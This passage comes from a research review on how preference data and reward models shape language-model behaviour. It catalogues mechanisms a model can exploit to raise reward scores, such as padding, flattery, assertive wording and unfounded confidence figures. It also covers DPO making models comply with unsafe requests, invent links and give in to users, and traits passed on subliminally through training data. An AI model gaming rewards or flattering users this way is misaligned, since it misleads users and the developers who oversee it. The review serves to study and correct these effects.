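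3. The reward model scores the edited versions. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
4. DPO trains the explainer to prefer explanations that passed over ones that failed.

Requiring the score to rise when a feature is added and fall when it is removed helps with imperfect rewrites. If the editing model also polishes the text, the polishing raises the score after both edits, even though the score should fall after a removal if the explanation is correct.

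The researchers tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. Between 38% and 48% of its explanations passed, depending on the reward model and the version of the explainer. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35–38% of the time, and those from an older method with a fixed list of attributes passed 19–23% of the time. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass. Training on the results helps, but more than half of the explainer's explanations still failed. GPT-4o's explanations sound just as reasonable when they fail, which is a reason for caution about studies like that of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who relied on GPT-4o's account of why people chose a response.

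For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers filtered the explanations for 50 pairs and grouped them into six mechanisms that a language model could exploit. They illustrated each mechanism by rewriting the same answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Mechanism | What the rewrite does |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | repeats the figure in a second sentence |
| Polished prestige style | changes "expect" to "anticipate" and "around" to "approximately" |
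| Contextual mirroring | first restates the earlier accuracy that the user gave |
| Scope broadening | mentions precision and recall, which the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate |

The last two both concern confidence. A reward model can give higher scores both to firmer wording and to precise statements of uncertainty, even ones that nobody calculated. A single feature called "confident" would either not capture the second preference or represent it as the opposite of the first.

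He and colleagues then used the mechanisms to repair three reward models. They added a mechanism to the rejected response in ordinary preference pairs, checked that the preferred response was still better, and trained on these targeted pairs. As a control, they trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model resists superficial tricks, and on its sycophancy questions alone. Each cell gives accuracy before training, after training on ordinary data, and after training on targeted data.

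| Reward model | All questions | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 68.6 / 66.2 / 72.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 77.6 / 72.4 / 78.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 1.7 billion | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 79.5 / 76.2 / 77.1 |

Ordinary data accounts for 60–71% of the overall gain, so the mechanisms account for only the rest. Ordinary data also made all three reward models slightly worse at resisting sycophancy, by 2 to 5 points, which suggests that adding more of it won't fix this problem. Targeted data more than made up the loss in two of the models.

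### Features inside a reward model

WIMHF applies a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the difference between two responses' embeddings. An SAE can also be applied to a reward model's internal vectors, and its features then describe what the model computes before it outputs a score. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 study on the forum LessWrong, trained SAEs on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The reward model was based on GPT-J, a now very old language model, and was trained on HH-RLHF.

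Each SAE had 32,000 features. The researchers used a quick approximation to find the 300 that seemed to affect the score most, then removed them one at a time and scored the text again. In one pair, removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response's score didn't change, because the feature wasn't active there. Other features lowered the score of any response containing a web address.

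Some features raised the score for qualities that don't make a reply better. When a user asked for the capital of France, a reply that said "You're right" and admitted to a mistake scored much higher than one that just gave the answer. Removing the three features identified as responsible reduced the bonus but didn't eliminate it. The same was true of most of the effects the researchers tested, so the features they found explain only part of the scoring behavior.

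A reader of the study then looked for the cause in the dataset. Among HH-RLHF pairs where just one response contained "https://", that response was rejected in 940 and preferred in 199, an 83% loss rate. Responses with "I don't know" lost 230 times and won 165 times, a 58% loss rate. WIMHF's estimate for uncertain or evasive responses in the same dataset is 57%. A word count, a description method and a feature inside a reward model therefore all suggest a preference against uncertain responses. Few people would have thought to count web addresses, so the reward model can help find differences that people would otherwise miss.

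The evidence is limited because the researchers looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest difference in score, and their test sentences were unlike anything in HH-RLHF. The same reader noted that the reward model might handle realistic responses more sensibly. Another reader suggested that simply looking at high-scoring responses and editing them might have revealed the same biases, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

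Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the SAE into the reward model. Their system, SARM, cuts a language model off at its middle layer and passes the vector for the last token through an SAE. The score is then a weighted sum of the features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where z is how active a feature is and w is its weight. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, M is 65,536, and at most 192 features are active for any response. Nothing else contributes to the score, so there is no unexplained remainder as in the LessWrong study. This didn't make SARM less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model trained on the same data.

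Each feature still needs a name, and the names GPT-4o gives can be too flattering. A feature it named "ethical considerations" has a positive weight. The texts that activate this feature include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The reward model may be rewarding polite closing lines as well as ethics. Someone who read only the name would miss this, as can also happen with WIMHF's features.

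The researchers also increased the weight of one feature associated with safety. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose, and the distribution of other scores hardly changed. The rise follows from the formula, because they chose a feature that is active on such responses. The near absence of change in other scores is more informative, because it means the feature was fairly specific. But one successful edit to a safety feature doesn't show that flattery, which depends on whether the user is right, has a similarly specific feature.

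### Repairs and their side effects

Researchers can also test whether they have found the right feature by changing a reward model and measuring the effect. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for individual neurons whose activity tracks one of five style features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. They fixed these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. In their main example, the FsfairX reward model originally scored a long, well-formatted answer about autumn leaves, which included an invented hormone, higher than a short one (−3.0312 against −3.0468). With the neurons fixed, the short answer scored higher (−3.0625 against −3.1250).

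Calling one result a loss and the other a win makes these scores look much further apart than they are. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the original gap corresponds to a 50.4% preference for the wrong answer, and the new gap corresponds to a 51.6% preference for the right answer.

Cruder corrections change accuracy more, both up and down. In RM-Bench, another benchmark, the better response is more elaborately styled than the worse one in the easy part and less so in the hard part. A method that estimates and subtracts the effect of length raised FsfairX's accuracy on the hard part from 50% to 80% but lowered it on the easy part from 88% to 60%, leaving the average unchanged. Fixing the neurons avoided this trade-off for FsfairX mostly because it barely changed accuracy, which was 49% on the hard part and 89% on the easy part.

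*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure towards others. If padding no longer earns a higher score, for example, a language model might use more lists or more confident wording instead. Two recent methods try to avoid fixing one known bias at a time. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses an SAE-style encoder to learn which attributes a reward model is sensitive to, then adjusts the weights that produce the score according to which attributes matter on a new dataset. Its main version raised scores on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points across five reward models.

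In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train reward models to ignore superficial attributes without identifying them. A language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as accuracy, and rewrites responses to be better or worse in each. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also trains on pairs of responses that are attached to an unrelated question and labeled as ties, because neither response answers that question and differences in length or style shouldn't affect the score. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. It could remove biases that nobody has described, but it depends on the language model's choice of qualities and doesn't identify what the original dataset rewarded.

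### From the reward model back to the data

A reward model's preferences can come from pretraining rather than its preference data, because reward models usually start as language models already trained on a huge amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models based on Llama or Gemma by scoring every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma models to words about love and relationships. On average, five of a Gemma model's ten highest-scoring answers were about relationships and none were about achievement.

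These reward models had different training data, so the researchers also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same Skywork pairs and settings for both. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, even before their developers had trained them to follow instructions. Someone who examined only the Gemma reward model could have concluded that Skywork's annotators valued love over freedom, but would have drawn a quite different conclusion about the same labels from the Llama model.

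More data reduces the problem. In these experiments, about 100,000 preference pairs were enough to close most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap between either of them and Qwen, a third model family. Two other reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model. One-word answers are an unusual test, and the effect on full responses could be smaller.

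Comparing several base models only partly separates the two sources. Bharadwaj and colleagues averaged over two Gemma and two Llama reward models, which should cancel some of the differences between the families but not any tendency they share, and a bias toward long answers could easily be one.

A reward model can also miss a preference that the labels contain, so a test that finds no bias in the model is weak evidence that the dataset has none. The reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Arena may have missed some of what influenced voters, although some of its errors must come from noise in the votes. Reward models can still learn weak signals. One learned the planted preference for lists from less than 1% of its data.

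The source of a preference matters less to a developer who is about to use the reward model, because a language model trained to maximise the score will be pushed towards that preference either way. DPO's score, by contrast, is relative to the starting model and begins at zero for every response, so it inherits no preference at first, although the starting model's habits remain in the text it writes.

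Finding out what the labels contributed to a reward model requires changing them. If two reward models start from the same language model and differ only in the labels for one feature, they inherit the same things from that model, so any difference between them must come from the data or from chance in training. Movva and colleagues made this comparison by flipping the labels on unsafe Arena pairs.

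## Whether a description predicts what a trained model learns

Movva and colleagues flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs with the largest values of WIMHF's refusal feature, where voters had mostly rejected a correct refusal. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the altered data.

On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, the reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would give 25%. The model trained on the original labels was right 8.9% of the time. Accuracy rose as the researchers flipped more labels, reaching 46.2% with 1,000 flipped. Accuracy in other areas, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

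A score of 8.9% is so far below chance that the original reward model must have been systematically scoring unsafe responses higher. Flipping the labels removed much of this preference, but the new model still scored the wrong response higher more than half the time. Part of the gain may come from the new model giving refusals higher scores in general. Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic refusals in this part of the benchmark all have the same label, so a reward model could do better there without assessing whether a request is harmful. The experiment didn't train a chatbot with the new reward model, so it doesn't show how much safer such a chatbot would be.

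### What flipping labels can establish

The two reward models differed only in the flipped labels, and a gap of 37 percentage points that grows with the number of flips is very unlikely to be due to chance. The labels on those 1,000 pairs therefore caused much of the original reward model's preference for unsafe responses.

The 31-point disadvantage for refusals in WIMHF's regression describes only the votes. A model trained on those votes might not have learned the pattern, just as Ravuru and Srivastava's text classifiers didn't learn a strong pattern in their data.

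The experiment gives weaker evidence about which feature of the responses mattered. Flipping a label reverses the preference for every feature that differs between the two responses. If the refusals in these pairs were also shorter and had fewer lists, the altered labels also trained the reward model to give higher scores to shorter responses with fewer lists. Pairs that differed only in whether the response refused would be better evidence.

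It would also help to compare WIMHF's way of choosing pairs with a simpler one, such as searching for common refusal phrases. *SAFER* (2025) makes a similar comparison. It selects pairs using 32 safety features from an SAE inside a reward model, alters the data and trains new reward models, then compares the results with those from selecting pairs by reward score alone.

None of this shows why people voted as they did. Some Arena voters may have wanted the harmful content, while others may have been testing whether a model would comply or disliked being lectured. These motives would all produce the same labels, and the reward model would learn the same thing from them. Movva and colleagues also note that a model can learn a feature that didn't influence people's choices.

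A developer who wants a safer reward model can fix the labels without knowing the voters' motives. The motives matter more when the developer is deciding whether to follow a preference. For example, a dislike of lecturing is a reasonable complaint about how a model refuses, and flipping the labels would discard that complaint along with the preference for harmful content.

### Adjusted Arena ratings

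Arena ranks models using the same votes, so Movva and colleagues also recalculated the ratings after flipping 1,000 labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Of 30 models, 16 gained or lost at least 50 points. The newer models that do best on Arena tended to lose the most points, which suggests they refuse less often.

On the usual scale for these ratings, gaining 112 points raises a model's chance of beating an evenly matched opponent from 50% to about 66%. That gain is surprisingly large for 1,000 flipped labels. Roughly 16% of Claude's comparisons would have had to change from losses to wins, so even if every flip had favoured Claude, it could have had at most about 6,000 comparisons. The flips also had to account for large changes in 15 other models' ratings. The direction of the changes is plausible, but their size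 needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Unlike the original ratings, the adjusted ratings estimate how the models would rank if voters had preferred the refusal in those 1,000 cases. The adjustment also reflects a judgement about what voters should reward.

### Two searches through Dolci

The Arena experiment began with a single feature that the researchers had already identified as harmful. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) tested more broadly whether the differences between preferred and rejected responses predict how a model will change. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs. The model first learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then was trained on the preference pairs with DPO. Comparing the model after each stage shows what the preference data added.

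The SAE in this study, unlike WIMHF's, takes as input the SFT model's internal activity on each prompt and response. It has about 65,000 features, many too narrow to count as a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to occur together.

They then searched the data in two ways. The prompt search starts from a type of prompt and looks for what the labels favour there:

1. For each pair, the program records which features are active in the prompt, and how much more active each feature is in the preferred response than in the rejected one.
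2. It groups prompt features that occur in the same prompts, such as requests for taboo fiction. Separately, it groups response features whose differences rise and fall together.
3. It selects the pairs whose prompts best fit a prompt group and tests whether the preferred responses in those pairs differ in an unusual way.

The feature search starts from a group of response features, such as those for religious topics, and looks for where the labels favour it:

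1. For each pair, the program records which of 814 feature groups are active in either response, without using the label.
2. It sorts the pairs into 512 clusters with similar content. A typical cluster has about 400 pairs.
3. For each pair and feature group, it counts the features that appear only in the preferred response, subtracts those that appear only in the rejected one, and divides by the number of features in the group. The result, u, is between −1 and 1.
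4. It compares u inside each cluster with u in the rest of the data.

The feature search ignores the labels when forming clusters because using them could make the result circular. If it separated pairs by whether the refusal won, the labels would favour refusals in one of the clusters by construction.

Both searches use the same kind of score:

Δ = (average u inside the cluster) − (average u outside it)

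For the prompt search, "inside" means the selected pairs, and u is the average difference in feature activity, measured in standard deviations.

Subtracting the outside average removes the general effect of length. If preferred responses are usually longer, many features will appear in them more often just because there is more text. Religious features might then have an average u of 0.05 throughout the dataset, even though the labels have nothing to do with religion. A cluster with the same average gets a Δ of zero. If u averages 0.20 in a cluster of questions about scripture, Δ is 0.15, which the general effect of length can't explain.

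The subtraction removes only what is common to the whole dataset. If preferred responses are especially long in one cluster, the extra length still affects Δ there. The subtraction would also remove a real preference that is equally strong everywhere, perhaps one for bold text. A positive Δ doesn't always mean that the labels favour a feature. For example, an average of −0.02 inside a cluster and −0.10 outside it gives a Δ of 0.08, although the feature is more common in rejected responses in both places. Readers therefore need the inside average as well as Δ.

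The 814 feature groups and 512 clusters form about 417,000 combinations, and some will have a large Δ by chance. The feature search splits the data in half and keeps only combinations for which Δ has the same sign in both halves. This is a weak test, because about half of all chance results would pass. The search also ranks the remaining combinations by the smaller of the two effects, which is better protection against chance results.

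### Predicted and observed changes

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues had the SFT and DPO models respond to prompts from Dolci, then ran the SAE on the responses. They compared the change in each feature group with the change they had predicted from the preference pairs. R², the share of the variation in the observed changes that the predictions account for, was 0.9 for the feature search and 0.58 for the prompt search. The prompt search probably did worse because its groups often contain only around 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

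An R² of 0.9 is high, and it is consistent with Moya and colleagues' analysis, in which the first step of DPO follows the average feature differences. The prediction could have failed, because the DPO model generated new responses and might have changed in ways not evident from the pairs.

However, the prediction and the check both used the same SAE. A behaviour that the SAE has no feature for would be missing from both, so R² could be high even if the model had changed in an important, unpredicted way. The test also doesn't measure whether the features have accurate names, because a group with the wrong name could still change exactly as predicted. GPT-5 mini wrote the descriptions, and the researchers checked them by reading examples.

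General changes in the responses could also raise R². If DPO made responses longer, features sensitive to length would increase as predicted, whatever they were supposed to represent. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the result doesn't show how well the predictions hold for conversations unlike the training data.

The researchers avoided some of these problems by measuring specific behaviours with text searches, benchmarks and LLM judges instead of the SAE. They also tried to prevent the model from learning the behaviours they didn't want.

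### Four ways to block a lesson

Once a developer has found an unwanted preference in a dataset, there are several ways to keep a model from learning it:

- **Filtering** removes the pairs, or the individual words, that would teach it.
- **Reward shaping** adds a correction to the DPO formula.
- **Steering** pushes the model's internal activity towards the unwanted feature during training, then removes the push afterwards.
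- **Inoculation prompting** adds a request for the feature to the training prompts, such as "Use emoji liberally", and leaves it out afterwards.

Steering and inoculation prompting induce an unwanted behavior during training, on the idea that a model learns less from examples of what it is already doing. If the training prompt asks for emojis, for example, the model can learn to use them when asked instead of everywhere.

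Reward shaping applies the same idea directly. DPO pushes a model towards the preferred response with a strength of 1 − σ(m), where m is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. When the scores are equal, the strength is 0.5. Reward shaping adds a correction to m when one response has more of the unwanted feature. If the preferred response has more, a correction of 2 reduces the strength from 0.5 to 0.12, so the model learns little from a label that the feature could explain. If the rejected response has more, a correction of −2 raises the strength from 0.5 to 0.88.

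Bhalla and colleagues first tried these methods on traits they had planted in about 5% of the training data, including overconfidence and frequent mentions of goblins. The methods generally reduced these traits substantially, although filtering individual words was less reliable for traits that affect a whole response. This tested the interventions but not the searches, because the researchers already knew which traits they had planted.

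Another experiment tested ways to reduce five kinds of formatting that DPO on Dolci makes more common: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. A text search can count all five, so the result doesn't depend on an SAE or a judge. Filtering words and reward shaping worked best, bringing the rates close to those of the SFT model with little loss of accuracy on reasoning and mathematics.

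Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Some detectors trained to find one kind apparently responded to formatting in general. Individual SAE features were more selective but had a smaller effect, perhaps because different features cover different uses of bold text. A description such as "prefers bold text" can therefore be accurate about the labels but too narrow for what the model learns, which seems closer to a general preference for heavy formatting.

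Style may account for much of what preference training changes. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) kept two Gemma models fixed and trained a small add-on that could influence them only by turning SAE features up or down. They trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a method similar to DPO, then switched off its changes to particular features. The table shows how much this reduced the improvement in the training objective.

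| Features switched off | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Style and formatting | 58% | 21% |
| Honesty, safety and ethics | 1% | 6% |

The add-on evidently relied more on style than on honesty or safety to fit the labels. Ordinary training may not work the same way, since the add-on reduced the larger model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to zero. A language model sorted the features into categories, and in some cases its decisions agreed only moderately with people's.

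### Compliance with unsafe requests

The feature search found clusters in Dolci where the labels favoured complying with an unsafe request over refusing it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore expected DPO to make models less safe, and used public safety benchmarks to test this on four models. Three of the models were trained on Dolci, and the largest on the Tulu 3 preference data. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the model gave harmful responses on the safety benchmarks, and the second is how often it complied with harmless requests.

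| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% / 89% | 21.7% / 99% | 15.6% / 96% | 4.0% / 84% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 12.0% / 90% | 13.2% / 98% | 5.8% / 93% | 1.4% / 80% |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | 9.0% / 90% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 98% | 3.4% / 96% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 7.4% / 88% | 19.7% / 98% | 5.0% / 94% | 0.3% / 86% |

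Ordinary DPO made all four models more harmful, as predicted, though only slightly for the smaller Olmo model. It also made all four more willing to answer harmless requests. The models seem to have learned to refuse less in general, which is partly an improvement.

The researchers favour reward shaping because it reduced harmful responses the most and because developers can adjust its strength. But with it, three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests than before DPO. Removing 5% of the pairs looks like a better compromise for most purposes. It brought harmful responses down to the pre-DPO level or below in all four models, which still answered more harmless requests than before DPO. For the two smallest models, the researchers tried several settings and reported the best, so those results are probably slightly too favourable.

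The other two methods were harder to use. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering worked poorly when the researchers applied it to the preferred responses, apparently because the model learned to counteract it. When they applied it to the rejected responses instead, the Tulu model's harmful rate fell from 17.9% to 8.8%.

Removing pairs provides the same kind of evidence as flipping labels on Arena, because the models differ only in a known part of their training data. The removed pairs were those in which a compliant response most clearly beat a refusal, so these pairs evidently taught the models to comply. The researchers chose them with a direction in the SFT model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts, not with the SAE clusters. The SAE identified the right behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test whether its clusters contained the pairs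 that taught it.

### Flattery, links and other behaviours tied to particular prompts

The prompt search suggested four more specific side effects of training on Dolci. Bhalla and colleagues tested each on 100 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, then tried to prevent it. The table gives the result of their most successful attempt.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
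| Clichés of crude fan fiction (scale of 1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented links on sensitive topics (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praising the user's physics question (scale of 1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

All four behaviours increased after DPO, as the search predicted. But the researchers picked these cases as some of the most interesting, so they don't show how often the search is right. The R² of 0.58 is a better guide to that.

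In one of the physics pairs, a user complains that nobody has properly explained what a photon is. The preferred response says the user is right to be frustrated and calls the concern "profoundly valid". The rejected response gives a textbook definition and then praises its own accuracy. The preferred response may well be better for reasons unrelated to flattery. Dolci's labels don't come from people, so the DPO model could learn this kind of praise without any human annotator having liked it.

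Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The researchers argue that the other behaviours are tied to broader ones. Flattery on physics questions, for example, combines a general manner with a specific topic, and Dolci contains too little flattery on other topics to separate the two. Links are easier to target because a text search can find them.

The small size of the tests is probably another reason. With 100 prompts, a rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a fall to 23% was too small to be significant. Counting hundreds of links allows a finer comparison. The attempt to reduce praise reversed 44% of the increase, compared with 15% for the attempt to reduce links, so the lack of a significant result for praise doesn't mean that the attempt failed.

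The researchers used a text search to find and remove 9,732 pairs (3.75% of the data) with links in the preferred response, but this had only a modest effect. The model still invented 354 links, nearly ten times as many as before DPO, so it must have learned most of this habit from other pairs, perhaps ones that reward responses for looking thorough. Removing the cluster of benchmark prompts didn't help, and the model named the benchmark 28% of the time afterward. A description can therefore predict a change correctly without identifying the pairs that cause it.

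The cause may also lie in an earlier stage of training. Removing the fan fiction prompts from the preference data had almost no effect. The researchers then searched the SFT data and found a much larger cluster of the same material. DPO seems to have amplified a behavior the model already had.

The results for general sycophancy are similar. The SFT model already scored high on a set of 15 sycophancy tests, and DPO changed its scores only slightly. The researchers found little clear flattery in Dolci outside the physics cluster. Reward shaping returned sycophancy to roughly its pre-DPO level, but strengthening the correction only reduced accuracy on other tasks. A description of Dolci could be correct that flattery is rare in the preference data, and the finished model would still be sycophantic.

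## Effects of preference data that a reader cannot see in it

Training data can also pass on a trait that none of its examples displays, an effect called subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, credit the standard experiment to Cloud and colleagues (2025). In it, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats continues sequences of random-looking numbers. After training on those numbers, a "student" model names the cat as its favourite animal more often, although the data contains nothing about animals.

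The effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original model, and some models hardly show it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding in one open model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. That probably isn't the full explanation for preference data, because *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, on LessWrong, reports that the effect of selected preference pairs grows as the add-on gets larger.

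Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that ordinary preference data can have such effects too. They selected subsets of real datasets in which the pairs seemed unrelated to the behaviour they wanted to produce. For example, models trained on these subsets took on a different persona or replied in a language that didn't appear in the data. The same subset produced the effect in models from different families.

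Preference labels can pass on a judge's trait to the model trained on them, even when a neutral model wrote the responses. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a neutral model wrote number sequences and a judge with a favourite animal chose the preferred ones. Training the neutral model on these labels moved it towards the judge's favourite, and training it on swapped labels moved it away. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. The labels came from the judge's internal probabilities instead of written verdicts, so it's less certain that an ordinary LLM judge would pass on traits this way.

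### Why reading more pairs doesn't help

Aden-Ali and colleagues attribute these effects to many tiny correlations adding up. Almost any example makes almost any behaviour very slightly more or less likely, even an unrelated one. In most datasets these influences should largely cancel, but if enough examples shift a behaviour in the same direction, a model can learn it.

Suppose each of 25,000 pairs has a 51% chance of leaning towards flattery and a 49% chance of leaning away from it. About 12,750 pairs will lean towards flattery, which is more than three standard errors above an even split. Someone who reads 100 pairs would expect 51 to lean that way, with a standard error of 5, so they couldn't tell the pattern from an even split. In practice, the reader couldn't classify even one pair, because its leaning might consist of a few slightly more probable words.

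This is a problem for every method that works by reading responses. ICAI's proposer explains one pair at a time, and VibeCheck's looks at five. Testing their proposals on thousands of other pairs doesn't help if the right explanation isn't among them. WIMHF uses all the pairs to find its features, but it starts from embeddings, which mainly represent meaning, and a language model names each feature from a few examples. The problem also applies to human auditors and feature counts.

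### Giving in to users after training on neutral pairs

Those experiments deliberately created hidden effects. The best evidence from an ordinary preference dataset comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that all the models could answer correctly, then objected to the answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer, which counted as sycophancy, 12% of the time before DPO on Dolci and 32% afterwards.

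Little in Dolci would lead a reader to expect this. Only 4% of its conversations have more than one turn. A text search found 11 conversations in which the user corrects a fact, none of which contains a sycophantic reply. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred response only 10.6% of the time. A reader who counted agreement in Dolci would therefore expect training on it to make a model less sycophantic.

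Blank and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the models that wrote the responses. In almost half of Dolci's pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training only on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

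The DPO formula suggests why. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the score that best explains the labels is

log(probability under the first model / probability under the second model)

DPO therefore trains the student to be more like the first model and less like the second, and this can include differences that the pairs never openly show. The researchers tested this by training 15 models on responses from different combinations of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

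The researchers also tried to find and remove the pairs responsible for the sycophancy, but removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce it. The same method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by removing 30,000 pairs. A random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect. The signal seems to be spread across the dataset rather than concentrated in a small group of bad examples that an auditor could find.

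It's less certain that the trait passed from teacher to student was sycophancy. Larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic on this test, so the correlation doesn't fully separate capability from sycophancy. Several of the objections also order the model to correct itself, so a student that had only learned to follow instructions more readily would do worse on them. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci barely changed scores on 15 other sycophancy tests, which also suggests that the change was fairly specific. Whichever trait the student learned, it was not obvious from the pairs.

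The effect also depends on how a dataset pairs its responses. The preference data for Tulu 3 contains responses from many models, and a GPT judge chose between them. DPO on that data slightly reduced sycophancy, but when Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. They recommend using preferred and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy. A developer can check this by testing the models, without detecting anything in the text.

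### Finding a description through the training loss

Hu and colleagues developed a description method for effects like these, called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent VErbalization). It looks for a system prompt, meaning a general instruction placed before a conversation, that would make a model behave as if it had trained on the data. Each candidate's score is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the data. SALVE has three steps:

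1. **Fit a soft prompt.** A soft prompt is a set of vectors that takes the place of the words in a system prompt. The program adjusts these vectors to reduce the loss and leaves the model itself unchanged. The vectors don't have to correspond to real words, which makes them much easier to optimise than text.
2. **Put it into words.** The program asks the same model to state its system prompt. This works surprisingly often, but the model may also give a generic answer such as "You are a helpful assistant".
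3. **Refine the wording.** The program builds the prompt one sentence at a time with a beam search, which keeps several candidates instead of committing to one. In each round, it generates 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts, measures the loss of all 64 results on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four. After 12 rounds, it returns the prompt with the lowest loss.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this search to lead back to the teacher's instructions. Suppose a model wrote the data while following a hidden prompt. The expected loss of any candidate prompt is then

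loss = C + D

where C is the same for every candidate, and D measures how much the model's response probabilities under the candidate differ from those under the hidden prompt. D is zero for the hidden prompt and can't be negative, so no other prompt does better. Two different prompts almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so the hidden prompt is also the only best answer.

The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data and a search that can find the best prompt, so in practice SALVE can only approximate the hidden prompt. For preference data, Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result about a modified version of DPO. They show that the hidden prompt is a best answer, but other prompts might be equally good.

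They first tested SALVE on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. The table shows how many of the 20 recovered prompts mentioned the right animal, and how often a model given the recovered prompt named that animal as its favourite. LARGO is an earlier method that also turns a soft prompt into words. In OPRO, a language model is given examples and the scores of earlier prompts, then proposes new ones.

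| Method | Prompts naming the animal | Model chose the animal |
|---|---|---|
| SALVE | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| OPRO | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Six other search methods | 0 of 20 each | 6–9% |
| The teacher's actual prompt | – | 98% |
| The model's default prompt | – | 5% |

OPRO is the closest of these to ICAI, because it relies on a language model to read the data. One of its prompts for the cat data described "a strict numeric puzzle solver", which reasonably describes the visible examples but misses the hidden trait. Putting a soft prompt into words seems to be the crucial step. The beam search mattered much less here, since picking the best of many complete prompts also succeeded in 18 of 20 runs.

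SALVE also found the trait in data that hardly changed a student's behaviour, including data for two Llama models. A description from SALVE can therefore correctly identify how the data was produced without correctly predicting what a model will learn from it. What a model learns depends partly on the training method, and Hu and colleagues produced the effect in the same Llama models by changing that method.

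### SALVE on preference data

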